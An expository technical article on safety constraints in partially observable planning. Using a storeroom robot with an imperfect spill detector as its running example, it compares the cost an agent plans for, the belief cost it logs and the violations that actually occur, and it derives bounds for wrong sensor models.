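# Safety costs computed from an agent's beliefs and the violations that actually occur

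## Safety constraints on states an agent cannot see

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions when sensors give incomplete information about the state of the world. A designer normally writes a safety limit in terms of the actual state, such as requiring a robot to stay off a contaminated floor, but the agent has only sensor readings and a model of how the state produces them. It uses these to compute a probability for each possible state and checks the limit against those probabilities, so the limit protects people and equipment only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate.

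Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route runs through a storeroom, and the robot must not enter a room with a solvent spill on the floor. The designer assumes that one storeroom in five has a spill, and that the vapour detector the robot can use at the door gives an alarm in 90% of rooms with a spill and 10% of clean ones. If there is no alarm, a spill is less likely but still possible. A robot that waited for certainty would never go in, so the designer has to restate "must not enter" in terms of probabilities or average damage before a planner can use it.

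Physical robots face the same difficulty. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) started a robot on a space-robotics platform from an unknown position and had it travel to a goal without entering a forbidden region. The robot could locate itself only by detecting when it hit a wall.

### The belief and its update

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the notation of Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, it consists of:

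- a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a set of possible observations, with an observation model $Z(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for progress on the task, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight;
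- an initial belief $b_0$, a probability distribution over the states before the first action.

The agent never receives $s$. It keeps a belief $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability it assigns to state $s$ given everything it has done and observed so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$ it computes a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

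The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of landing in $s'$ before any new reading, computed from the old belief and the transition function. The factor $Z(s',a,o)$ weights this prediction by how likely the reading is if action $a$ leads to $s'$. The denominator is the total of the numerators over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the storeroom, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged because scanning does not change the floor. If the detector gives no alarm, the two numerators are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for a spill and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a clean floor, so the probability of a spill falls from 0.2 to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. An alarm raises it to about 0.69.

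When an agent moves, its updated belief depends on the transition function. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of an agent in a row of four cells. The third cell from the left is a recognisable goal, and the other three look identical. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. The agent starts with equal belief in the three plain cells. After one step east without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth cells. After another such step, it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent never observes which plain cell it is in, but its belief shifts towards the fourth because that cell best explains two steps east with no goal in view.

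A single best guess about the state cannot replace the distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that is nearly certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It may do best to go and read a sign that tells it which floor it is on. They also point out that a properly computed belief contains everything in the past record that bears on the present state. Proper computation is a strong condition, because the designer supplies $T$, $Z$ and $b_0$ in the formula, and the real detector affects the result only through its readings.

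### A cost on the true state, an average over the belief

A constrained POMDP adds a cost function $C(s,a)$ and a budget $\hat c$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule that picks actions from the record of past actions and observations, or from the belief) with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \hat c$$

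The cost depends on $s_t$, the true state at step $t$. In the storeroom, $C$ could be 10 for entering a room with a spill and 0 for everything else. The budget could be 0.5 per delivery, with no discounting because the task is so short.

At the door the robot cannot evaluate $C(s_t,a_t)$, since it does not have $s_t$. What it can evaluate is the average of the cost over its belief:

$$C(b,a) = \sum_{s \in S} b(s)\,C(s,a)$$

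Entering after silence has a belief cost of 0.27, and entering after an alarm has a belief cost of 6.9. If only the most likely state counted, entry would have zero cost whenever a spill was less likely than not, even at a probability of 0.49. The averaging works the same way for continuous positions. In *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) place an agent in the dark on a line, with a belief centred on position 2 and a cliff at 12, beyond which every step costs 1. A jump of 10 would put half of the belief past the cliff, and the expected cost would far exceed the budget of 0.1, so the agent has to approach the light near position 10 in smaller steps.

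Kaelbling and colleagues noted that when this substitution is made for rewards, the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of observations and transitions, so its probabilities are the true ones and the averaged reward is the true expected reward. The same argument applies to costs, but only if the model is correct. A robot whose model of the detector is wrong can drive into a spill while computing a safety cost of almost zero.

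*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the cost of the hidden state and the cost computed from a belief. The constraint applies to the cost of the hidden state. The planner works in a second, simplified model, where the cost is an average over a belief computed from a limited window of recent observations and actions. In both models the policy acts only on observations and actions, so it cannot use a cost the robot incurs in later decisions unless the designer also makes that cost an observation.

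Operations researchers developed the POMDP from the 1960s on, and Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph set out the theory of constrained decision processes with fully visible states. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) combined the two in an early exact planning method, described in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*. Their motivating problems included the maintenance of bridges and airframes, where inspections reveal damage only imperfectly.

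Isom and colleagues require the budget to hold for every possible initial state, whereas Ho and colleagues average the cost over the initial belief. In the storeroom example, a robot that enters whenever the detector is silent has an expected cost of 0.2 averaged over all rooms, which is within the budget of 0.5, but an expected cost of 1 in rooms that have a spill. A budget on the average therefore relies on the designer's figure for how common spills are.

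Limits of this kind are expected-cost constraints. The other main family is chance constraints, which *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) treats in terms of execution risk. In the usual form, given in *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024), the designer marks certain state-action pairs as failures and requires that the probability of any failure during the run stay below a threshold $\Delta$. An expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 per failure limits the average number of failures, while a chance constraint limits the probability of one or more. The planner needs the belief in either case. In *ConstrainedZero*, the failure probability of a single step is again computed from the belief, as the total probability it assigns to states in which the action fails.

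### Planned cost, running belief cost and realized cost

For one policy and one run there are now three totals.

The **planned cost**, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t C(b_t,a_t)]$, is the expected total that the planner computes from its model before the run. The expectation is over the observations that the model predicts. The planner compares this number with the budget.

The **running belief cost** is $\sum_t \gamma^t C(b_t,a_t)$ along the observations the agent actually receives. Ho and colleagues write it $W(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The agent can compute and log it as it goes.

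The **realized cost** is $\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)$, evaluated on the true states. A simulator can calculate it directly because it generates those states. In a real building, someone has to inspect the floor to measure it.

The storeroom robot that enters after silence and takes a detour after an alarm has three kinds of run:

| Run | Share of runs in the designer's model | Planned cost | Running belief cost | Realized cost |
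|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, detour | 26% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence, entry, clean floor | 72% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Silence, entry, spill | 2% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 10 |

The robot's records are identical for the second and third kinds of run. If the designer's figures are right, each column averages 0.2 over many runs. In any single delivery, the realized cost is either 0 or 10, and the other two numbers are never 10.

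### Ex ante and ex post

A constraint can be judged ex ante, by the probabilities before the outcome, or ex post, by what happened. The robot in the last row of the table satisfied its constraint ex ante but still drove into a spill. This is possible because a budget on an expected total permits some bad outcomes. The robot could be sure of avoiding spills only by never entering, because its detector can always miss one. Ho and colleagues similarly observe that constraints forbidding every violation can be too conservative when uncertainty about the state is unavoidable.

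An ex ante judgement also depends on when one makes it. Ho and colleagues imagine a rover that can cross a cave by tunnel A, which has a 50% chance of containing rocks, or by tunnel B, which has no rocks but offers less reward. Rocks add a cost of 10 for wheel damage, the limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time. A policy of taking tunnel A whatever the sensor shows has a planned cost of exactly 5, so it meets the limit. In half of all runs, though, the sensor indicates rocks, which raises the belief in rocks to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. The rover still enters, because the constraint applies only to the average at the start, and the expected cost is 2 in the other half of runs. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and propose limits that also apply at every later belief. The sensor model in this example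 is exactly right, so a belief cost that rises above the planned cost during a run is not by itself evidence of a bad model.

A more troublesome ambiguity is that "ex ante" can refer either to the probabilities in the designer's model or to those with which the real process produces outcomes. Suppose the real vapour detector misses half of all spills instead of a tenth. The planned cost is still 0.2, because the planner uses the designer's figures. The true expected cost is also fixed before the robot sets off, but it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, twice the budget. The two sets of probabilities are the same in the setting of Kaelbling and colleagues, where the planner has a complete and correct model. Zaccaria and colleagues assume an agent that has to learn about an unknown environment through interaction, and they state the constraint in terms of that environment's probabilities.

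### Calibration and misspecification

Beliefs are calibrated when events to which they assign probability $p$ occur in a fraction $p$ of cases. The storeroom robot is calibrated about spills if about 2.7% of the rooms where it holds a belief of 0.027 have one, and the same holds for its other beliefs. Calibration is measured over many cases, so a single spill cannot refute a belief of 0.027. Calibrated beliefs can also be uninformative. If a fifth of rooms had spills, a robot without a detector that assigned 0.2 to every room would be perfectly calibrated, but its beliefs would not distinguish rooms with spills from rooms without them.

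Checking calibration requires a large enough record of true states. For structural failure, Isom and colleagues mention limits of the order of "no more than one in a million". At that level, even a large fleet may go for years without a failure to compare with the prediction, so its operators must largely trust the model's figure.

A model is misspecified when its assumed probabilities, or its assumptions about which events are independent, differ from those of the real system. The detector that misses half of all spills is an example of wrong probabilities. A wrong independence assumption is harder to spot. If the robot scans twice and treats the readings as independent evidence, two negative readings make a spill look very unlikely, even though a clogged air intake would cause both. Misspecification matters for safety only if it changes the probabilities that multiply the cost, so a wrong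 model of the corridor's lighting is harmless if it doesn't affect the robot's beliefs about solvent.

When the agent's belief understates danger, violations exceed the budget even though the agent calculates that they are within it. The robot stays within the limit if its belief overstates danger, but it wastes time on detours around clean rooms. The question is how much, in which direction and why the realized cost can differ from the planned cost and the running belief cost.

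## When belief costs and true costs agree on average

If the model is correct and the belief is exact, the difference between belief costs and true costs averages zero. This holds for any policy, cautious or reckless, that chooses actions using only the history of past actions and observations. Planning with belief costs depends on this result, and its proof shows which conditions a real system must meet.

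### The identity and its proof

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, derives the equality as a step towards a planning method. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(b_t,a_t)\right]$$

The left side is the mean realized cost and the right side is the mean running belief cost, both over real runs of the policy $\pi$. To prove this, we consider a single time step $t$ and then sum over time steps.

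1. Fix a history $h_t$. If the model is correct and the agent updates exactly, its belief is the true conditional probability of each state: $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$.
2. The agent picks $a_t$ from $h_t$. To someone who already has the history, the choice of action therefore carries no further information about the state, and $\Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t, a_t) = b_t(s)$.
3. Averaging the true cost with these probabilities gives the belief cost: $\mathbb{E}[C(s_t,a_t) \mid h_t, a_t] = \sum_s b_t(s)\,C(s,a_t) = C(b_t,a_t)$.
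4. Now average both sides over all the histories and actions that $\pi$ produces. By the law of total expectation, the mean of a quantity equals the mean of its conditional means, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(s_t,a_t)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(b_t,a_t)]$.
5. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add over the steps. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which gives the identity.

The planned cost is the right side of the identity, computed in advance using the model's probabilities for the observations. If those probabilities are correct, the planned cost equals the mean running belief cost, and all three costs have the same mean.

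The argument does not require a finite list of states. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) uses the same averaged cost for systems that drift continuously under random noise. Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, state that every policy on beliefs corresponds to a policy on histories with the same action probabilities, and that the best achievable value is the same for both. A planner with a correct model can therefore do as well using beliefs as using histories.

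### Where the proof uses its assumptions

- The initial belief, the transition function and the observation model must match the real system. Step 1 needs all three, and the planned cost needs them a second time to predict the observations.
- The agent must apply Bayes' rule exactly to the whole history. This is also part of step 1.
- The policy must use only the history, which is the assumption behind step 2. It may toss a coin, provided that the toss is independent of the hidden state. Ho and colleagues point out that the best policy for a constrained POMDP sometimes has to randomise.
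- The cost function in the planner must be the one by which the designer scores the outcome, or step 3 gives the average of the wrong quantity. Krishnamurthy allows costs that also depend on the next state and on the observations, because the planner can first average these out with the model.
- The total must be a plain sum of the costs at each step, as step 5 requires.

The third assumption can fail even when the model is perfect. Suppose a warehouse worker can see the storeroom floor through a window and sometimes stops the robot from driving into a spill. The robot's entry is then evidence of a clean floor beyond what its own readings provide, so the realized cost averages less than the belief cost. If information that affects the robot's actions but not its belief steers it towards spills instead, the realized cost averages more than the belief cost.

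Replanning causes a different mismatch. In the cave example from Ho and colleagues, always taking tunnel A has a planned cost of 5. A rover that replans after a reading of "rocks" switches to the rock-free tunnel B, because tunnel A now exceeds the limit. Its actual average cost is 1, since it takes tunnel A only in the half of runs where the expected cost is 2. The model is correct throughout, but the planned cost of 5 is for a policy the rover did not follow.

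The identity also covers costs and rewards that the agent does not see. In the model of Reisinger and Tam, a controller collects a reward at every step but can see it only after incurring a cost to observe the state. If damage leaves a trace, such as a wheel that starts to slip, that trace is an observation, and the agent has to use it to update its belief.

Additivity matters because the designer may care about more than the mean. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) explains that the belief is sufficient because expectation is linear. If one run with a total cost of 20 counts as worse than two runs with 10 each, the planner must also track the cost accumulated so far, even when it can see the state.

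### The storeroom with two scans

In the earlier storeroom example, one room in five has a spill and the robot's detector is right 90% of the time. Entering a room with a spill now counts as one violation, with a cost of 1. The robot may enter only if its belief in a spill is at most 1%. After one clear reading the belief is 2.7%, so it has to scan again. The example assumes that the two readings are independent given the state of the floor.

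The probability of a spill and two clear readings is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. The probability of a clean floor and two clear readings is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. The belief on entry is therefore 0.002/0.65, or about 0.31%, which is within the limit. In 10,000 deliveries the expected numbers are:

| Readings | Deliveries | Belief in a spill | Action | Rooms with a spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear | 6,500 | 0.31% | Enter | 20 |
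| One clear, one alarm | 1,800 | 20% | Detour | 360 |
| Two alarms | 1,700 | 95% | Detour | 1,620 |

Before the first delivery, the planner computes a cost of 0.002 per delivery, or 20 in total. During the deliveries, the robot logs a belief cost of 0.0031 at each of about 6,500 entries, also 20 in total. Inspectors who checked the floor after every entry would expect to find 20 spills. Most of the 2,000 spills add nothing to the cost because the robot detours around them.

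### Calibration is enough, for one policy

The averages can agree even when the agent's belief is not exact. Suppose that the robot reports a risk for each entry using some cruder method, and that a fraction $q$ of the entries with reported risk $q$ meet a spill. Steps 3 to 5 of the proof still hold with the reported risk in place of the history, so the reported risks add up to the expected number of violations. The reported risks only need to be calibrated on the actions the agent actually takes.

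Choosing the best action requires more than calibrated probabilities. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a summary of the history as sufficient if it yields the same state probabilities as the complete history. A calibrated probability can fall well short of this standard, like the 20% that a robot without a detector assigns to every storeroom.

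Whether an estimate is calibrated also depends on the policy used with it. A robot might compute its risk from the latest reading alone, reporting 2.7% after any clear reading and 69% after any alarm. If it scans once and enters only when the reading is clear, 2.7% of the rooms it enters have a spill, so the estimate is calibrated. Suppose the robot instead keeps scanning until it gets a clear reading. Because the detector misses a spill one time in ten, even a room with a spill eventually gives a clear reading. The robot therefore enters every room, and 20% of them have a spill, while it still reports 2.7%.

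The estimate fails under the second policy because that policy acts on earlier alarms that the estimate ignores. The detector and the formula are the same for both policies. An exact belief would account for the earlier alarms. It would be 20% after one alarm and one clear reading, and 69% after two alarms and one clear reading. It stays calibrated under any policy that uses only the history, because it already includes everything such a policy could respond to. A cruder estimate that passes a calibration test with one policy may be miscalibrated with another, and a search that favours policies with low reported risk can make the error worse.

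### What agreement on average leaves open

Even when every probability is right, the number of violations varies from one batch of deliveries to the next. If the deliveries are independent, the number of violations in a batch of 10,000 has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, and about 95% of such batches have between 12 and 29 violations. A site that makes 100 deliveries has an 82% chance of having no violations.

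The running belief cost is much steadier. It varies only with the number of entries, and its total over 10,000 deliveries is nearly always between 19.5 and 20.5. An operator watching it would see an almost constant rate of risk, while actual violations went from 13 in one batch to 27 in the next. The difference comes from averaging over the hidden state, which removes the variation that the robot cannot observe.

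A limit on the average cost also allows very risky individual decisions. Suppose the 1% limit applied to the average delivery instead of each entry. The robot's current policy averages only 0.2%, or 20 expected violations per 10,000 deliveries. Over those deliveries, the robot could also enter in 400 of the 1,800 cases with one clear reading and one alarm, chosen at random. Few people would call these entries safe, since each has a 20% risk, but together they add only 80 expected violations, which brings the average to exactly 1%. The identity still holds for this policy, with all three costs averaging 100 violations per 10,000 deliveries.

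Like Ho and colleagues, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to average budgets because an average over possible observations can hide an unlikely one that leads to an extremely unsafe belief. They also prove that the chance of being safe, as computed before an observation, is the average of the chances computed after each possible observation. An acceptable chance beforehand is therefore necessary for every later belief to be acceptable, but does not guarantee it. Their planner discards an action as soon as it finds that the action could lead to a belief that fails the safety threshold.

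Outcomes can vary widely even when the agent sees its state. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that gains one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it moves left, until it moves right. If damage must not exceed 5 units in any run, the best policy is to move left exactly five times, which always causes 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage is limited, to $c$ units, the best policy is to move left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is again 5 units, but a sixth of the runs have no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and about 13% have more than 10. The average reward is the same under both limits, so the wider spread brings no gain.

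### One step and the whole run

The storeroom robot's limit applies to each entry, and its risk accumulates over a shift. If a robot makes 100 entries at a risk of exactly 1% each, and the entries are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Even at the storeroom's violation rate of 0.31% per entry, a shift of 100 entries has a 27% chance of at least one violation. The robot can satisfy its limit at every entry and still be more likely than not to cause a violation before the end of the week.

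Without independence, the per-step figure only loosely limits the chance of a violation during a shift. If a hidden fault makes every entry a violation in 1% of 100-entry shifts, and the other shifts have no violations, the chance of any violation in a shift is 1%. If every shift instead has exactly one violation, at a random entry, the chance is 100%. In both cases, each entry has a 1% risk as assessed at the start of the shift, and the expected number of violations is 1. The identity concerns expected totals, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

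If the 1% is the risk at each step given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the survival probabilities multiply, and the 63% follows without assuming independence. Zhitnikov and Indelman also condition on survival so far when they predict risk. A robot that is still operating cannot have been in a state that would have destroyed it, so they discard the unsafe states from its belief before computing the next step.

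*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety limit, including limits on the expected total, on each step, and on the probability of any unsafe state in the run. The first and last of these are related because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer who wants a whole-run risk of at most 1% over 100 entries can cap the expected number at 0.01, for instance by allowing 0.01% per entry. This cap is almost exactly as strict as necessary when violations are rare and independent, but it can be up to 100 times too strict when they come in clusters, as with the hidden fault.

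Because of this slack, a limit on the expected total cost is not interchangeable with a limit on the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a training method that had handled only expected totals so that it could also limit the probability of a collision during an episode. They note that a suitable cost can make the first limit imply the second, but that the two are not equivalent.

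If each run can count only one violation, the expected total cost up to any step equals the probability that a violation has occurred by then. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) meets this condition by sending the agent to an absorbing state, one it can never leave, after the first violation, so the total cost is always 0 or 1. The identity therefore also covers whole-run risk if the hidden state records whether a violation has already occurred and the belief covers that record. Some safety filters use the belief in a related way to bound whole-run risk.

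Discounting weakens the guarantee for long runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start. The discounted total is the probability that a violation occurs before the process ends, if the process has a 1% chance of ending at each step. A robot that must operate for a fixed number of steps needs a different calculation.

Averaging over time has a similar weakness. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a whole-run safety limit with a limit on the average safety probability across steps, because a learning algorithm can optimise the average directly. Meeting the average limit is necessary for whole-run safety but not sufficient. If one step in a 100-step run always fails and the other 99 never do, average safety is 99%, but every run contains a violation. The paper therefore tightens the averaged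 limit enough to guarantee the original one up to a chosen time.

### Two readings of a satisfied constraint

A claim that a robot "satisfied its constraint" can be read ex ante, based on the information the robot had, or ex post, based on the harm that occurred. Zhitnikov and Indelman explicitly choose the ex ante reading, calling an action dangerous if the agent believes it is. The two readings agree on average over many deliveries if the model is correct.

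The ex ante interpretation is the right one for judging a decision. A robot that enters after two clear readings and meets a spill has followed its rule and could not have used those readings better under it. A robot that enters after one clear reading has broken the 1% limit, although 97.3% of such entries end without harm. Judging by outcomes would be a poor way to find or correct a bad rule, because an engineer would pass nearly all of these forbidden entries and blame the robot for the permitted entries that happened to meet a spill.

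The ex ante reading is too weak for certifying a system because it uses the agent's own probabilities, so a robot with a faulty detector and a confident model can satisfy it at every step. The inspector has to check enough of the actual floors. If 300 inspected entries include no spill, the inspector can rule out a risk of 1% or more per entry at the usual 95% level, since a robot with a 1% risk would have no spills in 300 entries less than 5% of the time. The storeroom robot, whose true risk is 0.31%, would pass this test only about 40% of the time. If the test instead allowed up to four violations in 1,000 entries, the storeroom robot would pass about 80% of the time, and a robot with a 1% risk would still fail more than 95% of the time.

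These figures assume that entries are independent and that the robot follows the policy it will use in service. If the operator later lets the robot rescan after an alarm, the inspector's count no longer applies, for the same reason that calibration under one policy need not carry over to another. Adding up the belief costs in the robot's log can't replace inspections, because the total estimates harm only if the model is correct, and inspections are needed to check that.

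## How a wrong observation model separates the two costs

When the storeroom robot's model of its detector is accurate, its planned, running and realized costs all average 20 violations per 10,000 deliveries. Suppose the detector ages until it misses 40% of spills, while the robot's model still assumes the original 10%. Nothing else changes, so the robot still enters only after two clear readings, when it computes a 0.31% probability of a spill.

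### A detector that misses four spills in ten

The probability of a spill and two clear readings rises from 0.002 to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, while the probability of a clean floor and two clear readings remains 0.648. In 10,000 deliveries, the robot enters about 6,800 rooms, and 320 of them have a spill. It logs a belief cost of 0.0031 at each entry, or about 21 in total, so the realized cost is about 15 times the running belief cost.

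With the real miss rate in its model, the robot would compute a belief of 0.032/0.68, or 4.7%, after two clear readings. That is nearly five times its 1% limit. It would need four clear readings in a row before it could enter.

The running total barely moves because the robot adds 0.0031 per entry whatever is on the floor, and the number of entries rises only from 6,500 to 6,800. Over 100 deliveries, the expected change is from 65 entries to 68, which is well within ordinary variation. Over 10,000 deliveries, a total of 21 is slightly outside the usual range of 19.5 to 20.5, but it gives no sign of danger. The robot would also make 6,800 entries if the detector worked normally and only 16% of rooms had spills, and it would then cause about 16 violations. An operator who monitors the running belief cost cannot tell this case from the one with 320 violations.

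The raw readings contain more information than the total. In the designer's model, the two readings disagree in 18% of rooms, whether or not there is a spill. With the aged detector, they disagree in 48% of rooms with a spill, which raises the overall figure to 24%. An operator who counted disagreements would find about 2,400 instead of the expected 1,800 and could conclude that the model was wrong. The operator could not tell from the counts which figure was wrong, because two readings per room cannot separately determine the share of spills, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

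### Other faults in the same detector

The table gives expected totals for 10,000 deliveries. The robot's model and its rule for entering are the same in every row.

| Real behaviour of the detector | Entries | Running belief cost | Realized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 6,500 | 20 | 20 |
| Misses 2% of spills | 6,481 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Misses 20% of spills | 6,560 | 20 | 80 |
| Misses 40% of spills | 6,800 | 21 | 320 |
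| Misses every spill | 8,480 | 26 | 2,000 |
| False alarms in 30% of clean rooms | 3,940 | 12 | 20 |
| Repeats its first reading | 7,400 | 23 | 200 |

As the miss rate rises from 2% to 100%, the realized cost grows by a factor of 2,500, while the running belief cost grows by less than a third. Extra false alarms cut the running belief cost by 40% because the robot enters fewer rooms, but they don't change the number of violations because the rooms it now avoids are clean.

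If the detector misses only 2% of spills, the robot's outdated model makes it too cautious. One clear reading then lowers the true probability of a spill to 0.55%, which is within the limit, so a robot with the correct model could enter at that point. It would enter about 7,240 times and cause about 40 violations. The robot with the outdated model requires a second clear reading and takes about 760 unnecessary detours.

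The last row has a different kind of error. Each reading on its own is right 90% of the time, as the designer assumed, but the second reading copies the first, perhaps because vapour lingers in the sampling tube or the software returns a stored value. The robot treats the copy as independent evidence. It enters every room where the first reading is clear, and 200 of those 7,400 rooms have a spill.

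A technician who tested this detector with one reading per room would find exactly the specified error rates, because the fault shows up only when the same room is read at least twice. More scanning would widen the difference between the two costs. If the robot required three clear readings, its computed belief on entry would fall to 0.034% and its running total to about 2.5, but it would still meet 200 spills.

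### A bound from the size of the error

The examples suggest that a small error in the observation model should have a limited effect, at least over a short run. A standard argument makes this precise for any fixed policy. A policy is fixed if the same history always leads to the same action, or to the same probabilities over actions. The argument still applies if the robot computes its belief with the wrong model, because that computation is part of how the robot turns a history into an action.

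Let $Z$ be the assumed observation model and $Z^*$ the real one. For an action $a$ that leads to state $s'$, the total variation distance between their predictions is

$$d(s',a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o \left|Z(s',a,o) - Z^*(s',a,o)\right|$$

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of readings. It ranges from 0, when the models agree, to 1, when they have no possible reading in common. Let $e$ be an upper limit on this distance over all states and actions. With the aged detector, the distance is 0.3 in rooms with a spill and 0 in clean rooms, so $e = 0.3$. We assume that the initial belief and the transition function are correct.

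The proof runs the assumed system and the real system side by side, in what probabilists call a coupling:

1. Start both systems in the same state, and use the same random numbers for their transitions and for any random choices by the policy.
2. Draw each pair of readings so that they match as often as possible. In a room with a spill, one can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1. The assumed detector gives a clear reading if the number is below 0.1, and the real one does so if it is below 0.4. Each detector then has its proper miss rate, and the two readings differ only when the number is between 0.1 and 0.4. In general, two readings drawn this way match with probability at least $1-e$.
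3. As long as all readings have matched, the two histories are the same. The policy therefore takes the same actions, and the two systems remain in the same state.
4. After $H$ observations, the systems are still together with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. In those runs, either both have had a violation or neither has.

The probability of a violation in the real system therefore differs from the planned probability by at most

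$$1-(1-e)^H$$

For a discounted total, let $c_{\max}$ be the largest cost of a single step, with the smallest being zero. At step $t$ the agent has received $t$ observations, so the two runs have separated with probability at most $1-(1-e)^t$, which is no more than $te$. The expected costs at that step differ by at most $t e\, c_{\max}$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding over all steps gives

$$\left|\text{mean realized cost} - \text{planned cost}\right| \le \frac{e\,\gamma\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

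The robot computes its running belief cost from the history, so the same argument bounds the difference between the mean of that cost and the planned cost. The means of the running and realized costs can therefore differ by at most twice that bound.

For two scans with $e = 0.3$, the first formula gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. The two detectors behave identically in clean rooms, so extra violations can occur only in the 2,000 rooms with a spill. The bound is about $0.51 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}020$ extra violations, while the example has 300. In the other 720 cases, the aged detector turns one alarm into a clear reading, but the other reading is still an alarm, so the robot detours anyway.

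A different policy can reach the bound exactly. Suppose the designer assumes the detector never misses a spill, but it actually misses 30% of them. In the designer's model, a single clear reading proves the floor is clean, so a robot that scans twice could reasonably enter if either reading is clear. In a room with a spill, the planned probability of a violation is zero, but the real probability is 0.51. A tighter guarantee therefore has to account for the policy as well as the size of the error.

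For the detector that repeats itself, tests of single readings would give $e = 0$. The bound would then imply no extra violations, but the robot has 180. The coupling requires $e$ to limit the difference between the detector and the model given the history as well as the state. In a room with a spill, a clear first reading guarantees a clear second reading, but the model gives that second reading a probability of 0.1, so the distance at that point is 0.9.

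The bound also becomes weak over long runs. An error of one percentage point allows the probability of a violation to change by up to 63 points over 100 observations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the discounted bound is 99, while the discounted total cost of any policy is at most 100. Replacing $te$ with $1-(1-e)^t$ in the sum lowers the bound to about 50, which is still too high to certify much.

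### Wrong priors and wrong sensors

Better bounds are possible if the system forgets its past, because an early misreading then stops affecting later costs. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, prove bounds of this kind when the transition function and the observation model are both wrong. In the case most like the one above, they compare the cost that the approximate model predicts for its own best policy with the cost of that policy in the true system. The difference is at most

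$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{K_1}{1-\gamma K_2}\cdot\frac{3D}{2}\,(d_T + d_Z)$$

$d_T$ and $d_Z$ are the total variation errors in the transition function and the observation model, on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. $D$ is the largest distance between two states, $K_1$ is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance, and $K_2$ measures how strongly the next belief depends on the present one. The result requires $\gamma K_2 < 1$. If $K_2$ is below 1, this bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the coupling bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

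This formula applies when the controller updates its belief with the true model and uses the wrong model only to choose its policy. The storeroom robot also uses the wrong model to compute its belief. Demirci and colleagues treat that case separately and give explicit limits on how far the resulting cost can exceed the best achievable. This excess has two parts, one from planning with the wrong model and one from the discounted distance between the agent's belief and the correct belief at each step.

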